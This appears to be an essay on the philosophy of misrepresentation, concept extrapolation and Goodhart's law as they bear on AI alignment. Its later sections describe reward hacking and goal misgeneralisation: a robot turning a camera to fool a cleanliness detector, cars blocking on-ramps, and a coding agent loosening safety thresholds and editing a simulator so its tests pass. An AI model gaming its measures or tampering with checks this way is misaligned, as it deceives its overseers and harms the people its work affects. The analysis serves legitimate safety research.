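Frogs have no community to correct them. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, and the frog shoots out its tongue. This usually gets it a fly. When the frog snaps at a moving pellet, it makes a mistake if the system represents flies, but not if the system represents small, dark, moving things.

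This is an example of what philosophers call the disjunction problem, named for the "or" that gets into the content of a representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* introduces it with someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. If a mental state represents whatever causes it, then this person's state represents "cat or crumpled paper", and the person was right. That theory implies that nobody can misrepresent anything.

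Fred Dretske looked for a simple natural case of error and considered ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into the oxygen-free sediment where they can live. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can draw them upwards and kill them. We could say either that the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment and indicated it wrongly, or that they have the function of indicating the local magnetic field and did so correctly.

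Many philosophers have tried to settle such cases by biological function, meaning what natural selection favoured a trait for. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but selection favoured them for pumping, so pumping is their function. Jerry Fodor objected that if flies and small, dark, moving things always went together where frogs evolved, selection can't distinguish a fly detector from a detector of small, dark, moving things. *Darwin and Disjunction* replies that a representation counts as a solution to an evolutionary problem only under some descriptions, and that foraging theory depends on choosing the right description.

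For the frog, though, both descriptions are part of the causal explanation. Detecting small, dark, moving things helped it survive because those things were food. Ruth Millikan concludes that the state represents frog food, because the frog's prey-catching system contributed to survival only when there was food in front of it. Karen Neander concludes that it represents something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eye can't respond to nutritional value and selection can't have favoured an ability that frogs never had.

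Paul Pietroski illustrates the disagreement with imaginary colour-blind creatures called kimu, which acquire a mutation that makes them respond to red and enjoy it. Every morning they climb a hill to look at red things. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the new brain state represents the absence of snorf, but on Neander's it represents red. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk over to it.

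Training a network leaves the same question open. Relying on "small and black" reduced the dog classifier's errors because the small black things in the pictures were dogs. A follower of Neander could say that the classifier represents small black things and is right about the rock, while a follower of Millikan could say that it represents dogs and is wrong. The people who wanted a dog classifier don't have to resolve this, because the answer is wrong by their standard under either theory.

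Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependency, which he first published in 1987, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Roughly, crumpled paper can trigger a person's cat concept only because cats do, but cats would trigger it even if paper never did, so the concept means "cat". In the dog classifier, rocks and dogs trigger the same output for the same reason, and neither connection depends on the other, so by Fodor's test the output would mean "small black thing".

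A reader commenting on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* makes a more practical proposal. To judge whether people have correctly identified a horse by their own standards, the reader would look at their predictions, such as how the animal will look from another angle or what it will do if offered a carrot. Someone who mistakes a rock for a dog at dusk expects it to move and soon finds that it doesn't. A classifier that returns only a label makes no such predictions, so no failed prediction can lead it to correct itself.

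### Smiley faces

If the standard comes from what people want, a system has to learn what they want. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this would be much harder than it looks. He criticises Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to have machines learn to recognise happiness from human faces, voices and body language, and then to build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky had earlier objected that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do, so the smiley faces would not fool it.

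Yudkowsky argues that telling two things apart is a different problem from deciding whether both are smiles. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible 256×256 black-and-white images, and 2^(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Some of the rules that fit the training pictures count a molecular smiley face as a smile and others don't, and which rule is correct depends on what people want.

He calls this an unnatural category, one whose boundary depends sensitively on complicated human values. We reject the molecular smiley face because we don't want a galaxy full of them. If we were classifying artworks, we might say the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint. So the right boundary for "smile" can change with the purpose.

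Some new cases also raise considerations that played no part in the original labelling. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a moral dispute. He argues that pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece can't teach a machine whether ending her life support would be murder. No ancient Greek was in her condition, so the question didn't influence anyone's labels.

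AI safety researcher Alex Turner responded years later by asking a language model about the tiny molecular smiley faces, which it correctly rejected. Turner also thinks counting possible concepts is the wrong way to predict what a learner will do, because actual learners strongly favour some concepts over others. The essay mocks the idea of learning chess from winning and losing games, but neural networks now play chess extremely well.

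The counting argument needs an account of which rules learners favour. The experiments on simplicity bias provide some of this for image classifiers, which often favoured the wrong rule. Language models, however, learn from an enormous amount of text in which people discuss what they want and why, which is far more informative than a few labelled faces. Turner's example is only one answer from one model, and the model may have read that answer, since the smiley faces had been a well-known example for years. Even so, it seems clear in 2026 that language models can describe ordinary human preferences about new cases.

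Some readers defended Yudkowsky by saying he always expected a highly capable AI to know what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to act on that knowledge. Turner has a point against this defence, because Yudkowsky's essay says the real problem is communicating the boundaries of categories like "good", and a model that describes such a boundary correctly has learned at least part of it.

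Even so, a system can state a boundary without acting on it. In Hibbard's design, the learned happiness detector supplies the machine's goal. If that detector gives molecular smiley faces a high score, the machine has a reason to make them, even if another part of it can explain why nobody wants them. Armstrong makes the same distinction between an AI that knows which course people would consider best and one that follows it. Turner's test provides evidence about the model's knowledge but doesn't measure what the model would do.

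### When a concept splinters

A molecular smiley face is a new object in a world that otherwise works as before, but sometimes people's whole picture of the world changes. Armstrong calls the result model splintering. On AXRP, he describes it as a breakdown in the features or concepts on which someone had built a goal.

Take gases. In the simplest model, a gas has a pressure P, a volume V, a temperature T and an amount n, and these obey PV = nRT, where R is a constant. One mole of any gas in a one-litre vessel at 300 kelvin should then have a pressure of 24.9 bar. The van der Waals equation improves on this with two numbers for each substance, a for the attraction between its molecules and b for the space they take up:

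P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V².

The pressure is now about 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. "A mole of gas in a litre at 300 kelvin" used to describe a single situation but now covers many. An instruction that mentions only "the gas" may no longer be specific enough to follow.

Armstrong represents a model as a set of features F, a set of environments E in which the model works, and a probability distribution Q that connects the features. A refined model covers everything the old one did and is better in some way, such as accuracy. A "refactoring" of a reward R defined in the old model is any reward in the new model that matches R in all the old situations. The reward splinters if it has several natural refactorings that differ in the new situations.

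He illustrates this with a factory, borrowed from Yudkowsky, that handles two kinds of object. One kind is red, smooth, cube-shaped and dark at night, and the other is blue, furry, egg-shaped and glowing. The old reward counts red objects. Let N with a subscript be the number of objects with a given feature. Then the reward

w₁N_red + w₂N_smooth + w₃N_cube + w₄N_dark

gives the same total as the old one whenever the four multipliers add up to 1. Armstrong's oddest choice is −1 for red, 0.5 for smooth, 1 for cube and 0.5 for dark. An ordinary red cube still scores 1 and an ordinary blue egg scores 0. But a smooth, dark, blue cube scores 2, so an agent with this reward and a pot of paint would paint every red cube blue.

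A grue-like rule such as "count every red object except the one that arrives next" also agrees with the old reward so far. If such rules were allowed, every reward would splinter whenever anything new arrived. Armstrong therefore allows only natural refactorings, but he defines these with words such as "simply" and calls his own terms weaselly. His formalism shows where an old goal has become ambiguous, but it relies on a prior judgement about which extensions are sensible. People sometimes do want a strange exception. One reader imagined a factory manager who keeps one object of each kind in a display case for visitors, and a sorting robot should leave those objects alone.

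Some concepts have only one plausible successor when they are extended to new cases. Newton's formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², and the relativistic one, mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1), differ by less than one part in a trillion at 300 metres per second. At 60 percent of the speed of light, they give 0.18mc² and 0.25mc², and physicists use the relativistic formula. Armstrong says that concepts in physics usually have a single successor like this, with energy in general relativity as a possible exception. Temperature has at least two successors, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, which physicists use, and how hot or cold something feels.

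"Honour" broke up much more thoroughly. The word has covered reputation, chastity, nobility of soul, vengeance and the right to go first, though people in honour cultures would probably have said it was one definite thing. Armstrong asks how badly things would have gone if Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Telling Homer to use our concepts instead wouldn't help, because ours will break up as well. Armstrong expects this of happiness, which for now tends to go along with friends, health, interesting thoughts and a continuous sense of self.

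### Dogs by way of wolves

A concept may go through several such changes in a row. In *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, Armstrong argues that the result can depend on their order. Suppose someone who knows only small black dogs moves to a place that also has wolves and Saint Bernards, and comes to count all of them as dogs. When this person later encounters every kind of animal, the natural extension may be "dog-wolves", because wolves are now among the examples. Going straight from small black dogs to the full range of animals would have produced the ordinary category of dogs.

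One reader found such order effects plausible in general but the dog example unconvincing, and couldn't think of a better one. We can test the example with a simple learner and some invented numbers. We score everything by how much it differs from small black dogs, and the learner draws its boundary at the widest gap in scores beyond its highest-scoring example.

In the middle environment, Saint Bernards are at 4, wolves at 6 and rocks at 20. The widest gap is between wolves and rocks, so the learner classifies wolves as dogs. In the full environment, other dogs fill in 1, 2 and 3, and other animals appear at 7.5, 8.5 and so on up to 19.5. The widest gap is now between 4 and 6, so a learner that starts from small black dogs alone picks out exactly the dogs. If its examples already include wolves, the widest gap beyond them is between 6 and 7.5, so it picks out dogs and wolves.

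So a sensible rule can produce the effect, but only because the learner treated its own guess about wolves as evidence. If it had gone back to the original small black dogs each time, the detour would have made no difference. The reader's doubt also seems fair about people, who would probably notice that wolves were a doubtful case and might drop them from the category after seeing more animals. But many zoologists put dogs and wolves in the same species, so "dog-wolves" isn't an absurd category.

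Armstrong also suggests that someone might leave out the Saint Bernards in the middle environment and end up with "small dogs". This works only if the learner remembers that it ruled out Saint Bernards. Otherwise, with wolves and Saint Bernards both left out, the examples are the same small black dogs as before, and extending them to the same environment should give the same answer.

His example of factory objects is clearer. Suppose every red object in training is a cube and every cube is red. A learner that perceives only colour will keep counting red objects when it meets objects whose colour and shape vary independently, even if it later learns to perceive shape. A learner that perceived both from the start would see that its training fitted "red" and "cube" equally well. The colour-only learner settled on "red" without any evidence that favoured it over "cube".

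### Heat and suffering

In August 2026, Armstrong argued that carrying values across a change of model is strictly harder than carrying over empirical concepts. An empirical concept has to help an agent predict and influence the world. If it stops doing so, people can revise it, as they did with heat, or drop it, as they did with vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force. An AI with the goal "avoid human suffering" can't drop the concept of suffering just because its new model of physics doesn't include it. To keep that goal, the AI has to work out what counts as suffering in the new model.

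He adds that unlimited observation and computation would be enough for the empirical task but not for extending a value, because that involves moral choices that observations don't settle. Failed predictions are evidence that something is wrong with an agent's concepts, but an agent that has extended "suffering" badly may still predict everything correctly, including how its own actions will affect people.

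The contrast is a little too sharp. People do abandon value terms or narrow them, as has happened with honour in many places. Observation also bears on values: whether an animal feels pain is partly a biological question, and Armstrong himself says an agent trying to get from "smiling" to "true happiness" would have to learn a lot about hormones, brains and what people report. A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts independent of our opinions, would deny that the extension is a matter of choice. But even a realist has no instrument for detecting those facts, so in practice the agent would still have nothing like a failed prediction to correct it.

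Armstrong doesn't conclude that every extension is equally good. On AXRP he says there is no "true essence of human value" to find, but he also describes a relatively straight line from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote that phrase did not intend women to vote, but later generations judged that the principle extended to them, and most people now regard this as an improvement.

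### Rocks, wolves and life support

Despite these puzzles, the black rock is still not a dog. Goodman's and Kripke's arguments apply equally to every concept, so they give us no reason to trust "small and black" over the ordinary idea of a dog. Everyone who has that idea would say the rock isn't a dog, including the people who asked for the classifier. Armstrong is similarly confident that neither statues of happy people nor stories about them count as happy people, although he has no definition of happiness that covers every possible future.

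Wolves are different because whether they should count as dogs depends on the purpose of the category. A geneticist may reasonably group them with dogs, but someone who runs a kennel should not. A classifier that groups wolves with dogs is therefore wrong only if its users, like the kennel owner, need the two kept separate. They can correct it by specifying that purpose.

In the Terri Schiavo case, people could agree on the medical facts and the purpose of the question but still disagree about the answer. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are fundamentally underdefined. More feedback helps with the first kind, but when preferences are underdefined, the people giving feedback would have to make up their minds first, and their answers could depend on who asked and how. He considers it underdefined whether someone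 without continuity of experience could be happy, and says the question has no answer until people choose one.

People must therefore agree on the right answer before a conflict case can show that a system learned the wrong rule. Scoring a system on cases like Schiavo's measures its agreement with whoever wrote the answer key.

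## What happens when an optimiser pursues the rule?

A classifier that mistakes small black rocks for dogs makes this error only when someone shows it such a rock. But if an agent is rewarded for every object it brings home that the classifier labels a dog, its choices determine which objects get classified. It then has a reason to look for the rocks, because they are easier to collect than dogs.

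### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect by their causes.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise and affects every inexact measure. Suppose an exam score is the sum of knowledge and luck, which are independent and vary equally. Students who score 40 points above average will typically be about 20 points above average in knowledge. Picking the top scorers still selects for knowledge, but less well than their scores suggest.

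Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. Say a farmer has tried up to five bags of fertiliser on a field and found that each adds about a tonne to the harvest. The true gain from x bags is x − 0.01x² tonnes, so a rule of one tonne per bag is off by at most a quarter of a tonne in the range tested. At 100 bags, though, the rule predicts 100 extra tonnes and the true gain is zero.

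Causal Goodhart happens when an intervention breaks the link between a measure and the goal. For example, a teacher who wants students to learn may notice that students who learn more tend to get better grades. If the teacher then raises the grades in the school's records, the students don't learn any more.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. In a well-known story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the reward. The manager of the nail factory responded to the bonus in much the same way.

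Armstrong expects distinctions to fail through extremal Goodhart. Adversarial Goodhart is usually the same failure, except that somebody creates the new cases on purpose. Causal Goodhart often fits too, because honest marking would rarely give a top grade to a student who had learned nothing. Regressional Goodhart is different because the exam is slightly unreliable even for the students it was designed for, whereas a distinction in the strict sense makes no errors inside its environment.

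### What a nearly correct proxy can cost

AI safety researcher John Wentworth holds that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation. A short derivation supports him. Let U(x) be the true value of an option x and V(x) its proxy score, and suppose the two never differ by more than e for any option. Let x* be the option with the highest true value and x′ the one with the highest proxy score. Then

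U(x′) ≥ V(x′) − e ≥ V(x*) − e ≥ U(x*) − 2e.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because x′ has the highest proxy score. The option that maximises the proxy is therefore worth at most 2e less than the best option, however hard the optimiser searches. The worst case occurs when the best option scores e too low and another scores e too high. If e is 1, for example, options worth 8 and 10 can both score 9.

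But the limit on the error has to hold for every option the optimiser can reach. A farmer who never uses more than five bags loses at most half a tonne by trusting the rule, while a farmer who can buy a hundred has no guarantee of that limit. A distinction has zero error inside E, so maximising it there loses nothing, but its error outside E has no guaranteed limit.

Some earlier work on misspecified rewards assumed such a limit everywhere, but *Correlated Proxies* finds that the assumption fails in many realistic cases of reward hacking.

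### When mistakes are cheap

If a detector outputs only yes or no, a single mistake anywhere makes e equal to 1, and the bound no longer limits the loss, even if the detector is extremely accurate on average.

Suppose a restaurant chain photographs its kitchens every night, and a detector judges whether each one is clean. Human cleaners had left the kitchen clean in 40,000 of 100,000 photographs, and the detector got all of these right. It misjudged only ten of the 60,000 dirty kitchens, because somebody had knocked the camera towards a clean wall. Its overall accuracy is 99.99 percent.

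The chain then gives the job to a robot. The robot gets a reward of 1 when the detector outputs "clean", minus 0.01 for each minute it works. Cleaning takes 40 minutes, for a total reward of 0.60, while turning the camera to the wall takes one minute, for a total of 0.99. A robot that can find both options will turn the camera every night, and the detector will be wrong every time.

The robot's behaviour depends on whether the quickest false positive takes less time than the quickest real success, not on how rare such photographs were when people did the cleaning. Engineers could fix nine kinds of mistake out of ten and gain nothing if the tenth still took less than 40 minutes to exploit. But a detector that the robot could fool only by building a replica kitchen would be safe to optimise, because cleaning would be easier. A less capable robot that never discovered the camera trick would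 also clean, so the detector might work well for years until somebody upgraded the robot.

### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* measures such failures against a base policy, which here is how the human cleaners work. A proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it achieves less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, high average speed goes with short commutes when people drive normally. Self-driving cars that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

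The paper's main theorem gives a lower limit on the true reward of any new policy. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

where both gains are relative to the base policy and in units of its standard deviations. The term χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the old ones. To compute it, divide how often the new policy reaches each situation by how often the base policy does, average this ratio over what the new policy actually does, and subtract 1.

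In the kitchens, r is about 0.9998. A robot that always turns the camera is always in a situation that the cleaners produced once in 10,000 nights, so χ² is 9,999. The proxy gain is 1.22 standard deviations, but the square-root term is 2.04, so the theorem guarantees only that the true reward won't fall by more than about 0.82 standard deviations. The true reward does fall by that much, as the share of clean kitchens drops from 40 percent to zero.

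Suppose instead that the robot raises the share of clean kitchens to 70 percent and the camera faces the wall no more often than before. Then χ² is only 0.375, and the theorem guarantees that at least 69 percent of kitchens are clean.

The theorem applies only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does. If the robot found a trick that no cleaner had ever used, even by accident, χ² would be infinite and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Somebody also has to estimate r by checking the true reward on a sample of ordinary cases.

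### Why results improve before they get worse

Optimising a proxy often brings real improvement at first, which makes the later decline easy to miss. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain this pattern geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, for environments with finitely many states and actions. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space.

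In a two-dimensional version of the problem, a help-desk agent has 12 hours. Solving a customer's problem takes two hours, and brushing a customer off takes one. The company wants solved problems, but the proxy counts closed cases of either kind. The agent begins with one of each. The steepest way to raise the proxy is to increase both equally, which the agent can do until four solved problems and four brush-offs fill the day. After that, it can close more cases only by replacing each solved problem with two brush-offs. It ends with 12 brush-offs, and the true reward, the number of solved problems, has risen from 1 to 4 and then fallen to 0.

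The proxy and the true reward point 45 degrees apart, so progress on one is at first progress on the other. They conflict once the agent reaches the boundary and has to move along it. If solving a problem took one hour and a brush-off took two, the same proxy would have led to 12 solved problems.

Karwowski and colleagues tested proxies in many small simulated environments, such as grids and trees. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. This isn't a failure rate for rewards that people design, because people don't design rewards by mixing in random ones.

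They also derived a rule for when to stop. If we know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, we should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Beyond this point, some true reward within that angle would begin to fall. For the help desk, this threshold is 1. The rate of gain is 1.41 until the agent reaches the boundary and 0.45 afterwards, so the agent stops at the boundary, with four solved problems.

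The rule also stops at four in the version where continuing would have produced 12. In the experiments, it prevented every decline but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

### How noise can be enough

The 2e bound also fails for random errors with no maximum size, so Wentworth's contrast isn't quite complete. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error. They mostly assume the two are independent, and ask what happens to G among the options with the highest M.

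What happens depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. If G and the error are both normally distributed, G keeps rising as selection gets stricter, although its correlation with M slowly fades. If G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential distribution, G rises and then levels off. If the error follows a power law, under which huge errors are much more common, G rises and then falls sharply, because almost every option at the very top is there due to a huge error.

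With heavy tails, even a good measure is safe only for mild selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate that when the correlation between M and G is 0.9, choosing fewer than about the top 48 percent of options may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14 percent. Safely picking the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible outcomes into four. (In the table, G means its average among the selected options.)

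| Outcome | What happens as selection on M gets stricter |
| --- | --- |
| No Goodhart | M stays correlated with G, and G approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but G still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | G stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | G falls to its minimum |

(El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly, for any case where M and G become negatively correlated among the top options.)

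If the error is independent of the goal, selecting for a high score does no worse on average than choosing at random. A better option needs a smaller error to reach a given score, so the options that reach it are on average at least as good as a random choice. When the errors follow a power law, the goal therefore falls from its peak only back towards the average. Selection can do worse than random only if the errors are larger where the goal is lower, and a distinction can easily have errors like this outside its environment.

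Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more, the outcome is still benign. They also construct a case in which large errors occur mostly where the goal is low. In one version, the goal averages 1 over all options, but only about 0.0025 over those with M above 20. Here a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster, so the outcome doesn't depend only on the tail.

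Making a measure more accurate can even ruin it. Suppose the measure M is the sum of a normally distributed goal and an independent normal error with twice the standard deviation. Options with a very high M then have a goal value of about M/5, which grows without limit as M rises. If the error is then removed for every option whose goal value is more than one standard deviation from the average, only mediocre options can still get a lucky score, so nearly all the highest scores belong to them.

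Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can write down everything people want from a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can measure the tail of the error, and the error can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves out. From this and the tail results, they infer that strong Goodhart is a plausible default and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

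The argument is weakest where it infers a default. The theorems cover a few families of distributions, and not knowing which one applies isn't evidence that the worst one does. Developers can also check real results during optimisation and stop when these get worse. That works only if they can recognise the decline and it happens slowly enough to reverse, so the argument is stronger for systems whose failures would be hard to notice or undo.

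### Can anyone specify enough?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would have to give an extremely capable agent for its goal to be safe. In their model, the designer fixes a proxy reward over outcomes in advance. The agent then learns how the world works and chooses the policy that maximises the proxy.

They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. A robot with a random, untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function would do everything it could to rearrange the world in some arbitrary way. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two baselines.

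Their first theorem states that a safe proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × D(s, q)

bits of information about the true reward. Here s is the safety threshold, and q is slightly above the value that comes from maximising an arbitrary reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how hard it is to mistake a coin that lands heads with probability q for one that does so with probability s. The number p is the highest chance, averaged over the ways the world might be, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. Dividing by p makes the requirement much larger because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will turn out to be possible. The proxy has to identify safe outcomes for a huge range of circumstances.

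If s is 0.5 and q is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 2.3 billion bits. A human judgement about which of two outputs is better carries at most one bit, so supplying that much information through such judgements would take billions of them. But 2.3 billion bits is about 290 megabytes, far less than the text used to train a large language model. Much of that text has little to do with what people want, though, and the real p may be far smaller than one in a billion. Without some estimate of these numbers, we can't use the theorem to tell whether the requirement is out of reach.

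The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent cannot generalise from one outcome to any other. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and p becomes the chance of reaching a given group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance would still be tiny, because they expect similar outcomes to be possible or impossible together. This is plausible for narrow groups, but a capable agent could nearly always reach a group as broad as "people remain alive and free". Then p would be close to 1, and the lower limit would drop to 2.3 bits. The result therefore depends heavily on how broadly the agent's concepts generalise.

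In their example, a coding agent manages an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could patch the reward to prevent this failure once somebody had thought of it, but nobody can list all such failures in advance.

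A third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, even very little information about the true reward allows some proxy to do better than the harmless baseline, if the agent optimises that proxy only weakly.

### If the agent knows it has a proxy

An agent could also take into account that its goal is only a proxy. Armstrong examines the simplest case in *All I know is Goodhart*. The true objective is U = V + W, where V is the proxy and W is the unknown difference between them. If the agent thinks W is as likely to be any given function as its negative, the possible values of W cancel out on average, and the agent does best by maximising V.

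But when people bring up Goodhart's law, they usually mean something more specific, namely that maximising the proxy would be worse than some default policy π₀. If π_V is the policy that maximises V, this means

W(π₀) − W(π_V) > V(π_V) − V(π₀).

The right-hand side can't be negative, because π_V has the highest proxy score. The inequality therefore rules out more than half of the possible differences, and the rest no longer cancel out. The agent should now maximise V plus the average of the remaining W, which can favour a very different policy.

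For example, a cleaning robot might have three options. Doing nothing has a proxy score of 0, cleaning has 6 and turning the camera has 10. The robot is unsure only about the last, where W is either 12 or −12 with equal probability. Turning the camera has an expected true value of 10, so the robot does that. If somebody tells the robot that maximising the proxy would be worse than doing nothing, it can infer that W is −12. Turning the camera is then worth −2, so the robot cleans instead.

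One reader objected that a single bit of information can't help much. The robot might think of hanging a photograph of a clean kitchen in front of the lens, which has a proxy score of 9.9. The warning covered only the policy with the highest score, so the robot will use the photograph unless it sees that this trick has the same flaw as that policy. Armstrong agrees that the agent would need more information than the warning to find the true objective. He adds that the restriction gets stronger as agents get more powerful, because the right-hand side grows with how far an agent can raise the proxy.

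Similarly, an agent at the help desk could know that its proxy leaves something out and still not know when to stop pursuing it, because that depends on whether brushing someone off takes more or less time than solving their problem.

### Do agents look for extremes?

All these results concern systems that push a score upwards, and people disagree about how far real AI systems will do this. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, started one version of this dispute by pointing to programs that generate pictures of faces. Nobody gave these programs a list of what a face needs, yet they draw normal faces without leaving out the nose. Grace took this as a reason to doubt that a machine would leave out something essential when learning human values.

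Critics replied that a generator draws typical faces, whereas an agent uses its values to pick the best option it can find. They thought the proper comparison was the image that a face detector scores highest, which they expected to look nothing like a face. The pictures of dumbbells with arms attached came from a search of this kind. One critic similarly argued that searching for an excellent essay requires a reliable way to recognise excellence, which a program's ability to write typical essays doesn't provide.

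Grace's defenders answered that good image generators don't work by maximising a detector's score. They can combine a model of realistic images with a detector that steers the output towards the desired kind. An agent might plan similarly, by choosing among realistic plans with a preference for good ones.

We can write this compromise as a formula. The system picks an option x with probability proportional to

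p(x) e^(λs(x)),

where p(x) is how often the generator would produce x anyway, s(x) is the detector's score and λ is the optimisation pressure. (The weakly optimising agent in Goldilocks' Law follows a formula of the same form.)

Suppose ordinary faces score 10 and some nightmarish pattern scores 30, but the generator alone would draw that pattern only once in a trillion images. At λ = 1, about one image in 2,000 shows the pattern. At λ = 2, all but about four in a million do. Staying close to typical images works well up to a point and then fails abruptly, and the detector's scores on ordinary faces don't show where that point is.

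The critics also argued that favouring typical outputs does little harm with faces, because people want faces that look like other faces, but that a valuable plan may need to be unlike anything people have done before. They predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce nightmarish faces, if any, when steered by a face detector. Nobody in the exchange reported trying this. A defender replied that a system could gradually become more original by retraining on its own results, and that people plan for strange futures without much difficulty. This is a reasonable reply about the generator, but the detector would then have to judge increasingly unfamiliar plans, so its concept of a good plan would also have to generalise correctly.

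An agent can also end up with an extreme policy without searching for one while it runs, because training is a search. A robot that never compares its options may still turn the camera every night if it once did so by accident during training and received 0.99 for it.

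## What do agents learn when the reward is right but the training is ambiguous?

Turning the camera to the wall earned reward only because the detector was wrong about the picture. An agent can also fail when the reward is correct in every situation, if something else always accompanied that reward in training. Suppose the coin in a video game is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. An agent that learns to run right collects as many coins there as one that learns to fetch them, but it collects fewer once the coin is placed elsewhere.

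Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent trained on a correct reward stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define it using a set of training environments E and a set of test environments E′. Let R be the true reward, R′ some rival reward, and π_R the policy that does best by R. An agent with policy π misgeneralises if there is a rival R′ for which

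in E: π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R

in E′: π ≈ π_R′, but π_R′ ≉ π_R.

The agent behaves like a maximiser of R′ in both settings. Nobody can see this in training, because a maximiser of R would behave the same way there. R′ is related to R roughly as "small and black" is related to "dog".

Taken literally, the formula is too broad. For any policy, we can invent a reward that is 1 for whatever that policy does and 0 for anything else. An agent that does well in training but spins on the spot in a new level would count as misgeneralising, because it maximises such a reward in both settings. Armstrong and colleagues also require the agent to keep acting capably, and two papers from 2022 tried to make that requirement precise.

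Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare two explanations of an agent's behaviour. The agent could be pursuing one of many possible goals, or it could be a "device" that has no goal and reacts to its surroundings by a fixed rule. If the test reward is low and the goal explanation makes the behaviour more probable, the agent has misgeneralised. They tried this on scripted routes through a grid, and calculated a 99.99 percent probability that routes leading efficiently to the goal's old position were goal-directed, and a probability of about 93 percent that routes wandering mostly at random came from devices. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for agents trained on video games they had to propose a likely goal based on the behaviour.

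In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022; not the Shah who measured simplicity bias) count a system's behaviour in a new setting as goal misgeneralisation if it already achieves some goal other than the intended one, and a little extra tuning would get the system to do the intended task there.

### Competent at the wrong thing

One of their examples shows how this differs from a loss of competence. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing it for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. When researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner past every obstacle while its reward fell further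 below zero. An agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so this one would have done better had it been less competent. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to change its behaviour.

When a reward is misspecified, meaning that it fails to express what its designers want, an agent can score well while doing the wrong thing. The manager of the nail factory earned his full bonus for useless spikes, whereas the agent that followed the wrong partner, a case of goal misgeneralisation, scored badly on the reward it was trained on. Continuing to measure the reward after training can therefore expose goal misgeneralisation, but not misspecification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a single system can have both problems. For instance, an agent rewarded for the weight of nails might learn to keep the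 furnaces hot, because hot furnaces and heavy output went together in training.

### Coins, cheese and keys

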